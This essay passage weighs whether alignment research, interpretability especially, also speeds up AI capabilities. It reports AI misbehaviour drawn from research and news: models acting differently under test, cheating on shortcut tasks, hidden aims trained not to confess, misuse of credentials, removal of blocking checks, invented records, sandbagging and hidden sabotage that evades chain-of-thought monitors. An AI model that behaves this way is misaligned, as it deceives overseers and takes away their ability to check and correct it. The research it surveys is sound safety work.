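An attention head compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 100,000 tokens needs about 5 billion. A *state space model* avoids this by keeping a summary of fixed size and updating it at every token:

new summary = *A* × old summary + *B* × new token

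where *A* and *B* are tables of learned numbers. The work now grows roughly in line with the length. The drawback is that the summary may have lost "Potter" by the time "Harry" comes round again.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used small tests to find what state space models were missing. In one test, associative recall, a model sees pairs such as *a* 2, *c* 4, *b* 3, then *a* again, and has to answer 2. The paper sketched how a two-layer attention model solves this, and credited the Anthropic paper as the inspiration. Existing state space models were poor at recalling earlier tokens and at comparing tokens. The new architecture, H3, multiplies the outputs of two state space models, which helps it do both. H3 matched attention on the small tests. On a collection of web text, it came within 0.4 points of a transformer's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

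*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) built on H3 and introduced an architecture that replaces attention with long learned filters. It reported matching transformers with about 20% less training compute on texts of 2,000 tokens. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about the two architectures, points out that the Hyena team said their work "would not have been possible without" research including the study of induction heads.

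*Mamba* (2023) used induction heads as a test task. It trained two-layer models to complete induction patterns in sequences of 256 tokens, then tested them on lengths from 64 to 1,048,576. The Mamba model solved the task perfectly, even on sequences about 4,000 times longer than those it had trained on. Its main change was to let each token influence how the model updates its summary of the sequence, so the model can store relevant tokens and ignore the rest. On selective copying, a test that isolates this ability, the Mamba architecture scored 99.8% with its own layer, 56.4% with an earlier state space layer and 28.4% with Hyena's.

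By these grades, induction heads were a test task for all three architectures and partly a suggestion for H3 and Hyena. The architectures may not have depended on them much. Researchers were testing neural networks on copying and associative recall as early as 2014, and the mathematics of state space models came from a separate line of work called HiPPO. Research on induction heads gave a reason to think these tests mattered for language, which probably saved time. But researchers would probably have found the recall problem without it, because a language model that cannot repeat a name from the previous page has an obvious fault.

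State space models have survived, though mostly in mixed designs. By the end of 2025, AI21 Labs, IBM and NVIDIA had all released models that combine Mamba layers with some attention layers. They may have kept some attention because it still makes exact recall easier. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that Mamba does recognise repeated patterns, but needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. This explains a design that was already finished. Pure state space models have not displaced transformers, and developers of the strongest closed models publish too little about their architectures for outsiders to know whether any of them use state space layers.

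### Attention sinks

Many researchers are trying to use interpretability to build better models. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue over 200 papers and group the applications under alignment, capability and efficiency. They argue that making models larger is running into limits and that further gains must come from "surgically improving the model from the 'inside'". The number of papers shows how popular the idea is, but not how many of the results reached models that people use. The attention sink is one result that did.

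A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a *cache* that grows with the text. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the results for the most recent tokens. When Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues tried this in 2023, the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the cache. One 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity rose above 5,000, compared with a normal value of about 5.

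Xiao and colleagues looked at attention weights and found that many heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens were. They called these tokens *attention sinks*. A head's weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can't set them all to zero and learns to put the weight on a token that carries little information.

Suppose the first token has a score of 4 and three others have a score of 0. The first token gets a weight of about 0.95, and the other three share the remaining 0.05. Without the first token, the other three get 0.33 each. The head now passes on about 19 times as much from them as the rest of the model was trained to handle.

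The fix was to keep the first four tokens permanently, along with the 1,020 most recent ones, which brought perplexity back to 5.4. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.6, so their content hardly mattered. The method ran up to 22 times faster than recalculating the recent window for every new token, and it stayed stable over millions of tokens. The model still loses anything outside the recent window.

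The observation led directly to the remedy. Trial and error might also have found it, since some earlier designs for long documents already gave a few tokens special treatment. But without interpretability, the natural approach was to drop the oldest tokens, and that had failed.

Later designs let heads do nothing without using up a token. In gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, each head has a learned extra entry in the attention formula that can absorb unwanted weight. Alibaba's Qwen team added a gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero. With the gate, the share of attention on the first token fell from about 47% to about 5%, and the models did somewhat better on standard tests. The team compared many kinds of gate before working out why the best one helped, so knowledge of attention sinks mostly served to explain the improvement afterwards.

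None of these researchers was trying to align a model. The case is evidence that understanding a model can lead to a better one, but it isn't evidence about whether alignment researchers in particular will produce such insights.

### Heads with different jobs

If heads do different jobs, a developer could remove the unimportant ones. In 2019, Elena Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence. The model's score fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of translation quality. The heads that lasted longest as others were removed had recognisable jobs, such as tracking grammatical relations.

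However, knowledge of these jobs did not guide the pruning. The researchers gave every head a learned gate and penalised the model for keeping gates open, so training determined which heads to drop. They used interpretability to explain the result afterwards, but an engineer could have pruned the same heads without knowing what they did.

Researchers had found that a small group of attention heads, called *retrieval heads*, fetches specific facts from far back in a long text. DuoAttention, a 2024 method, keeps a full cache only for the heads that matter most for this. The other heads keep the attention sinks and a short stretch of recent tokens. If a quarter of the heads kept 100,000 tokens and the rest kept 256, the average head would store about 25,200 tokens, a quarter of the full cache. In practice, the method cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and sped up text generation by a factor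 of up to 2.18, with little loss of accuracy.

There are two reasons to give interpretability less credit here. First, although the idea of looking for two types of head came from studying heads, DuoAttention chooses its heads by optimisation on artificial data, much as Voita and colleagues did. Second, the saving drops to 1.67 times in models whose heads already share parts of the cache, a common design that requires no knowledge of what any head does and already provides much of the benefit.

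### Steering a model towards better reasoning

*Activation steering* changes a model's internal activity while it runs. A researcher records the activity on texts that show some property, such as careful checking, and on texts that do not, and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction *v*. During use, the model's activity *h* at some layer becomes

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*

where *α* sets the strength. For example, if the averages are (2, 5) and (1, 1), then *v* is (1, 4), and with *α* at 0.5 an activity of (3, 0) becomes (3.5, 2).

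People who want safer models and people who want more capable ones both use this technique. Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* named it as one of the few cases of interpretability leading to a new alignment method. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) reviews its use on reasoning. Researchers have found directions that correspond to behaviours such as reflection and backtracking, and the backtracking direction already exists in base models, before any training on reasoning. This suggests that base models have the basic skills and that reinforcement learning mostly teaches them when to use those skills.

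If a base model can already reason, a small change should be enough to bring that ability out, and the studies Hu and colleagues review suggest that it is. One group trained a set of steering vectors to guide a base model, and another trained a small adapter that changes each part of the network along a single direction. Both brought out reasoning with very few parameters. But the gain came from training, and the researchers found features they could recognise only when they examined the result afterwards. These findings help explain the trained models and might later suggest how to improve them. Developers who want better reasoning can already use the ordinary method of training the whole model.

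Steering works best after the model has finished setting out the problem, and steering too strongly can return the model to its original behaviour. Hu and colleagues list applied interpretability among the underexplored challenges, so researchers have probably explained reasoning models far more often than they have improved them.

### A probe that rewards a model

The most ambitious plan for improving models with interpretability is to use it during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026) describes the company's plan to see what each example would teach a model, then let the model learn only part of it. According to the essay, developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training recipe and start again.

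The essay's toy example is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes a model better at arithmetic, but also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two effects, Goodfire uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of them inactive at any moment, that people can label. For each feature, it calculates

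effect of the text on feature *j* = average over tokens of *a*ⱼ × (**f**ⱼ · **g**)

where *a*ⱼ is how active the feature is, **f**ⱼ is its direction and **g** is the training signal at that token. Suppose, on a single token, the pirate feature has an activity of 2 and a dot product of 0.3, while the arithmetic feature has 1 and 0.5. The effects are 0.6 and 0.5, so the text would change the model's manner slightly more than its mathematics.

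Deleting the pirate part of the signal does not work, because the model learns the same thing another way during training. Goodfire says there are algorithms that avoid this problem, but that its current techniques mostly shape relatively simple behaviours. It expects the same approach to help models learn from fewer examples and to give control over how training changes a model's values. This is a very clear example of the full five-step argument, though it is still only a plan.

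The company has published results for a simpler use of interpretability in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce *hallucinations* (false claims that a model presents as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They used *probes*, small classifiers that estimate whether something is true of a model from its internal activity.

1. The model writes long answers to factual questions. One probe marks the factual claims, and a second estimates the probability that each claim is false.
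2. When the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to maintain, retract or correct it.
3. Another probe scores the response. Retractions and corrections have separate probes, because a good retraction is not a good correction.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward is the probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic.

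The researchers trained the probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model that checked claims by searching the web. They also steered the model towards a ratio of 60 corrections to 40 retractions, because retracting is easier to learn.

Together, the trained model and its probes produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more cautious. Another 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, and only 10 from a change in the model's own habits. Without corrections in the running answer, the reduction was 31%, and the untrained model did about as well with the probes and corrections in place. So the monitor accounts for a large part of the effect, and training adds the rest.

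The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made an answer degenerate. The evaluation used the same grader and prompts that produced the training labels, although the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

The side effects were small. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it did not improve by saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. The trained model's score fell from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU exam questions and rose from 72.3 to 73.0 on school maths problems.

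### Did the probe beat the alternatives?

Prasad and colleagues compared the probes with two alternatives that do not use the model's internal activity. The first was to ask Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. The untrained model wrote up to 256 responses to each flagged claim, and each method picked the best. The probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than Gemma's own ratings. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about which correction was best that its ratings did not reflect. Eliciting such information lies between alignment and capability.

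The second alternative was to have Gemini judge every response. This would presumably work at least as well as the probes, which only imitate Gemini, but the researchers estimate that it would have cost $344,064 over the first 300 training steps, about 90 times the probes' $3,818. The researchers also suggest a mixed system that uses Gemini only when the probe's result is uncertain. If Gemini judged one response in ten, the system would cost roughly a ninth as much as using Gemini throughout.

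This is the best example of a tool so far, but it adds a cheap substitute for a good judge. A stricter test would compare the probes with a small ordinary reward model trained on the same Gemini labels, which is what a developer without interpretability would probably build. Prasad and colleagues give a reason to expect the probes to do better. A simple probe on a model's existing features can learn from fewer labels, and it has less freedom to pick up accidental patterns that the model could later exploit.

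### The objection that the model will learn to evade the probe

Critics call training on an interpretability signal "the most forbidden technique". If developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects a bad thought, the model may learn to have the thought in a form the probe misses. The developers would then lose both the behaviour they wanted and their means of checking for it.

Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The student writes a response, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes read the copy's activity. The student cannot raise its reward by changing its internal activity, because the probes don't read that activity during training. It can raise its reward only by changing the text it writes, and the other parts of the reward require that text to be legible and relevant.

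The safeguard seems to have worked in this experiment. After training, the probes picked out good responses about as well from the student's own activity as from the frozen copy's. Goodfire adds that the method has held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But even with a frozen copy, a student could still find a legible, relevant response that fools the probe, just as a model trained by RLHF can fool its reward model. Prasad and colleagues concede that further optimisation might change the result. Their main training run lasted 360 steps and concerned false facts, and a model with a reason to hide something might be a much harder case.

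The same objection applies to Goodfire's wider plan to choose which parts of a training signal to keep. One critic argues that this is safe only if people can identify and correctly interpret every part, because any training pressure they remove from the parts they recognise will shift to the parts they do not. Goodfire acknowledges that using interpretability in training could make it unreliable as an independent test. It suggests using cheap methods for training and different, more expensive ones for a check before release. The two sets would need different weaknesses, but the company admits that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information.

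Others think the general idea could work. On one account, human compassion depends on a reward that responds to a person's internal beliefs about a friend's suffering, even when the friend is far away. People do not usually learn to evade this reward as they grow older. This example shows that such a system is possible, but not that current methods resemble it.

If the critics are right, training on interpretability signals would still be dual use, but it could gradually make a probe less useful as a monitor. A developer who only wanted fewer hallucinations might accept that, but one relying on the probe to detect deception could not.

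### A challenge to name one advance

*Request* is a 2023 post asking people to stop advancing AI capabilities. In the comments, one participant claimed that alignment and capabilities research are deeply entangled because good interpretability tools would also be debugging tools. Another challenged him to name one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had "decisively influenced", and said that such research had so far had "pretty much zero" side effects on capabilities. To check a method for such effects, researchers could measure both its safety results and its general performance, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed.

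The reply was Hyena, which did not meet the challenge because it was never a leading design for language models. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* said much the same about H3. He wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances too, but as far as he knew, none had reached the strongest models or lasted as models grew. He attributed this to the *bitter lesson*, the observation that general methods with more computing power usually beat designs with built-in human insight. When asked for exceptions besides attention, he named skip connections, better ways of encoding a word's position, and a technique for stabilising training.

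The efficiency work is a better answer to the challenge. Research on attention sinks began with an observation about what goes on inside models, and OpenAI put a version of the remedy into its models, so the work influenced a leading developer. Calling that influence decisive would be a stretch, because the remedy made the models more stable and easier to run, but nobody has shown that it gave them their abilities. Among tools, Goodfire's probe comes closest to meeting the challenge, but it was used on a 12-billion-parameter model already well behind the leaders. On the published evidence, the challenge has been partly met for efficiency but remains open for capabilities.

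That evidence is incomplete because companies need not disclose how they arrived at a design, so a useful finding from an internal interpretability team might never be published. The same commenter also warned against taking much comfort from a long run of failures. So few capability ideas last that each failure is weak evidence, and a single idea that lasted could matter a great deal.

A poor record on capabilities is reassuring only if interpretability has done better for safety. Another commenter thought it had led to just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that far more papers of higher quality had used it for capabilities. Others replied that most of the field was trying to understand models in general, and that it was unfair to judge that work by its immediate products. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, around whether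 understanding how models work makes them safer, and say it is unclear whether current methods are enough for the failures that matter most.

The challenger's proposed measurement also misses part of what Goodfire did. By his test, *Features as Rewards* is a clear success for safety, with hallucinations down by more than half and general performance almost unchanged. But the method is a cheap way to reward behaviour that no computer can check, and Prasad and colleagues want to use it next to make a model's code and reasoning shorter without loss of performance. If that works, the benchmark scores of a model trained to hallucinate less will not have shown that the method could do this.

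## Kinds of alignment knowledge that add little capability

Goodfire's method may well spread beyond safety, but other alignment knowledge seems harder to reuse. People who want to work on alignment without speeding up AI look for knowledge that passes at least one of four tests:

- It concerns rare and very bad behaviour, as opposed to average performance.
- It concerns what a model aims at, as opposed to how it computes.
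- It reveals a fault without showing anyone how to build something better.
- Using it makes a model weaker, slower or more expensive.

The test about rare behaviour works because average scores hide rare faults. Suppose a coding agent does something disastrous in one task out of 100,000. Removing the fault raises its success rate by 0.001 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark would register. Even confirming the repair is expensive. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is

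(1 − *p*)^*n*

and this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. The developer would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. A company interested only in average performance has no reason to pay for them.

But faults that are rare at each step can be common over a long task. An agent that ruins its work in one step out of 1,000 finishes 99% of 10-step tasks but only 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Companies that sell agents for long tasks therefore want some of the same reliability that alignment researchers want. The overlap is smaller for deliberate misbehaviour, because an agent that cheats only when it can get away with it may not fail any tasks.

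### Ngo's table

Some people would rather not sort research by its effects. One of them is Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI. His *Defining alignment research* (2024) arranges AI research in a table by what researchers study and which failures they care about. The explanations in brackets are additions.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failures) |
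| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (finding the algorithms inside a model) | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) |

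Some alignment research focuses less on typical performance and more on rare misbehaviour, especially in situations where a model expects nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to cybersecurity. In principle every programmer could write secure software, but security takes different skills and rarely happens unless some team has it as its main job. He expects AI developers to face similar pressure to sacrifice worst-case safety for average performance.

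The rows run from making things work to understanding them. Ngo borrows the names of the lower two from psychology. Behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied how reward and punishment shape behaviour, and thought science could not study inner mental states. Noam Chomsky objected that behaviourism could not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers today are behaviourists about AI. That approach works for a narrow task, but he thinks a model that behaves consistently across many tasks is hard to predict without studying its internal goals and beliefs.

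Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left. He admits that the exact placement is subjective.

The columns fit the record fairly well. RLHF and scalable oversight, both in the middle, became ordinary ways to train models. The rows are a poorer guide to dual use, because under the five-step argument, knowledge of a model's inner workings is the kind that should transfer. Ngo himself lists interpretability among the alignment research that could advance capabilities, since activation steering may elicit more capable behaviour from a model. His rows show what he thinks alignment needs, and others may still be able to use that knowledge to improve capabilities.

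A reviewer of Ngo's post suggested asking whether a method is robust or fragile. A fragile method is good enough if developers can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but a robust method is needed when even one failure would be unacceptable. The reviewer also wanted research that explains underlying mechanisms, makes precise statements and studies people as well as AI. The reviewer conceded that most of these qualities help capabilities too, but argued that research without them is often enough to advance capabilities and probably not enough to solve alignment. On this view, researchers should accept that some of the work alignment needs will also advance capabilities.

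### Measuring what a model tends to do

Measurements of propensity seem to add little capability, since some of them barely correlate with general ability. Learning that an agent ignores a third of the warnings it meets shows a developer a fault, but not how to build a stronger model. The figure is useful only if the agent behaves in real use as it does in the test, so researchers also study *test awareness*, a model's ability to recognise a test.

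Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

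What a model took the test to be measuring seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test.

| What the model's reasoning gave as the aim of the test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model watching for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning, because the warning might be planted too. To check that the belief caused the behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. They matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and their sample of six models is small.

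In other models, mentioning a test can be enough to change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum contributor peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a single artificial task and a couple of days' work. It may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

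It is hard to see how anyone could use these percentages to make a model better at chemistry, but the test systems that produce them may help developers improve models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that OpenAI also tests models on recorded conversations, with a separate language model imitating the responses of software tools. Capable models notice inconsistencies in these responses, so OpenAI has to keep making the simulation more realistic. Developers who train agents by reinforcement learning also need realistic simulated workplaces, and could presumably use the same simulator. Steiner described this kind of instrumental dual use in the case of robustness.

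Propensity measurements also directly affect training. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. If the signs include cheating, acting on them may make training more productive, though no one has yet run the experiment that would test this.

### Auditing models that hide an aim

Researchers can practise finding hidden aims by putting one into a model themselves. Someone who helped build an early model of this kind estimated that it took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

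1. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.
2. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents.
3. They trained the models not to confess when asked, again in two ways, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. An AI agent investigated each model and finished with up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right.

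The agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits. Before training against confession, the models taught from documents confessed in about 51% of cases. The more effective of the two training methods reduced this to about 2%.

An agent that could only chat with the model found its hidden behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best tools, it did so more than half the time. Those tools used another model to write many varied prompts, without looking inside the audited model. One hidden behaviour was to praise only researchers from Anthropic, which an ordinary conversation would not reveal. One tool had the audited model write messages that a user might send. Some were from Anthropic employees, apparently because the model's training conversations had included such messages. The agent sent these messages back, received lavish praise, and worked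 out the rule.

Interpretability tools helped less overall but made a big difference in some cases. In models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the agent never found the opposition to AI regulation by chatting, but found it 88% of the time with a tool that answers questions about a model's internal activity.

So auditing research can do a lot without an understanding of mechanisms. Knowing that this model flatters Anthropic's staff doesn't help anyone build a better one. The knowledge also concerns an aim that rarely appears in ordinary use, so it passes three of the four tests. However, the researchers planted these faults, and a hidden aim that arose by itself might be harder to find.

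The problem is the agent that does the auditing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which clearly exposed a behaviour often failed to help the agent. It tried a good tool five or ten times and then went back to chatting, followed false leads, or saw the right evidence without drawing the conclusion. Any method that fixed these failures would make the agent a better investigator in general, including at debugging software or interpreting experiments.

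Sam Marks, one of the AuditBench researchers, had suggested in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise an auditing agent's score on standard tests. He took the idea from fields such as model architecture design, where researchers know exactly what they want and how to tell whether they have it. Ngo objected in reply that great science comes from new concepts, which can't be compared numerically with the old ones. A more practical difficulty for dual use is that the score also rises whenever the agent becomes more capable. To show that a tool had contributed anything, researchers would have to hold the agent fixed, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend for safety methods.

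Audits also find problems that companies want to fix. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Even a customer with no interest in alignment would complain about all of these. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into permanent tests and uses them to try out remedies. The remedies should improve the product, although mostly by redirecting abilities the model already has.

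### Keeping chains of thought readable

A reasoning model's chain of thought gives overseers a chance to catch a bad plan before the model carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. Several OpenAI researchers signed the paper, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to Gizmodo.

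Of the kinds of alignment work considered here, this one most clearly reduces performance. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found in earlier research that a fairly small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing. For example, if it costs a third as much per word and writes six times as many words, each answer costs twice as much. A company that handles millions of requests therefore has a strong reason to choose the model that writes less.

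In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, since a model without that control will find it hard to hide anything there. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it tested on more than 13,000 tasks that told the model to alter its reasoning in some way. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In some simulated attacks, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning.

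In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra's monitorability had fallen and called preserving it a core goal of its research. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of a secret code in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Yet Astra also did better than Sol on the company's alignment tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged for serious misbehaviour roughly half as often. A model can evidently become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time, but the loss of monitorability casts some doubt on the evidence that its behaviour has improved.

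OpenAI's design choices seem to have contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times so that the model can do more work before it writes each word. Safety experts told Fortune that they mainly feared other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead an effort towards an industry standard.

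The strongest counterexample is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which studied what makes chains of thought less useful to a monitor in order to keep them readable. The researchers found that models reason better without visible text if they are better at predicting text, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call these measures imperfect proxies. Even so, a safety team can use the findings to decide what to avoid, though avoiding it lowers performance. An engineer who wants fast reasoning that takes little compute can benefit a good deal from trying some of the same things.

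Not all such work gives an engineer an obvious use. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They use *mutual information*,

*I* = *H*(answer) − *H*(answer | reasoning)

where *H* is uncertainty in bits and the last term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. If a yes-or-no answer is equally likely to go either way, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the reasoning makes a reader 90% sure of the answer, 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied 0.53 bits. The method needs no labels and no monitor, which avoids the danger of teaching a model to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning the researchers had first made less readable. It also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models they had left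 alone, and that might interest developers for other reasons.

Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor too. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation, as reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The explanations may have persuaded it, but OpenAI gave neither a cause nor the number of records. If this happens often, developers who make sacrifices to keep reasoning readable will gain less safety than they think. GPT-6.2 Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

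### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is far from any of this engineering. Its researchers ask, for instance, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, or whether an agent pursuing a goal would ever let people switch it off. Logical induction, a well-known result from 2016, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The strongest argument that the field adds little capability is that this procedure is far too slow to run in practice and does not appear to have shaped any leading model.

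The people who worked on agent foundations were less sure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was long the field's main centre. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private unless somebody made a case for releasing a particular result. This was partly because MIRI hoped to become much less confused about how goal-directed minds work, and such insights might also help other people build them. Soares also wanted researchers to follow an idea wherever it led without first weighing whether they could safely publish it. He later gave interpretability researchers the same advice. Ngo cites the policy as an example of alignment research that might advance capabilities.

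The policy is evidence of what MIRI feared, but only weak evidence that the fear was justified, because outsiders cannot check whether the private results contained anything a developer could use. By the end of 2020, MIRI was saying that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, and it has since argued for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Its case now depends on gaining time rather than on a private theory. Ngo writes in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) that members of its former agent foundations team are still doing a lot of great thinking.

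An older piece of mathematics shows why a theory of agents might not stay harmless. In the 1950s Richard Bellman studied how to make the best sequence of decisions. His central equation gives the value *V* of a situation *s*:

*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* × *V*(*s*′)]

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the situation that follows, and *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If one action gives a reward of 5 now and none later, and another gives nothing now but leads to a situation worth 10, then with *γ* at 0.9 the second is better, by 9 to 5. The equation describes ideal behaviour, but it also became the basis of many reinforcement learning algorithms, including the one DeepMind used in the 2010s to train programs to play Atari games. That was about 60 years after the equation appeared, because researchers first needed fast computers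 and neural networks to use it on that scale. They now have both.

The reviewer of Ngo's table suggests that researchers begin with the parts of a theory of agents that do not help anyone build agents, because people assembling a dangerous machine should add the parts that make it dangerous last. The reviewer thinks this advice is still partly right, but that the problem may now be too urgent to do things one at a time.

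### What to aim at

Alignment also requires deciding what a model should want. Knowing which aims would be good for people does not seem to make an AI more capable. Steiner thinks abstract work on what it means for an AI to share human values is less useful to other people than practical alignment methods, and would like it to advance ahead of them. The reviewer of Ngo's table adds that people are confused about their own preferences, so the work has to study people as well as machines.

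Steven Byrnes, a researcher who looks to neuroscience for ideas about alignment, has drawn the line inside the brain. He divides it into two parts:

- The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up most of the brain's volume. He thinks it starts out knowing almost nothing useful and learns during a person's life.
- The *steering subsystem* consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its circuits, which produce signals such as pain, hunger and, in his view, the basis of social instincts.

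In an AI built on similar lines, the learning subsystem would be the learning algorithm and the steering subsystem would be the part that issues rewards. Byrnes thinks that understanding the learning subsystem would teach researchers much of what it takes to build powerful AI. He would like them to understand the steering subsystem first, because learning how it produces compassion would teach them something about how to give such an AI decent motives. Otherwise, he fears, people will be able to build a mind that learns as humans do without being able to make it care about anyone.

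This gives the aims-versus-computation test a definite form, at least for AI that resembles a brain. It also suggests that some knowledge of human motivation would be useless to someone who only wanted a stronger system. The main counterexample is curiosity, which Byrnes himself assigns to the steering subsystem. He thinks that an AI may need something like it to become generally intelligent. A child who finds new things rewarding learns more than one who does not, even if their brains learn equally well from the same experience. So knowledge of at least one drive would increase capability. Researchers would have to examine each drive separately, since compassion and curiosity are both aims but probably have very different effects on what a system can learn.

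Knowledge of human preferences can be commercially useful even when it doesn't make a system smarter, as RLHF showed. A government would need the same knowledge to make a model manipulate people more effectively, which is close to Ball and Hackemann's worry.

### Does the resistance belong to the knowledge or to the demand?

RLHF would have seemed to have little dual use when most researchers still thought it impractical, but ChatGPT changed that. Similarly, Ngo recalls that the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language once made little sense to machine learning researchers, who thought of goals as reward functions that a programmer sets. In both cases, the knowledge could have improved products all along, but other people only later came to want it.

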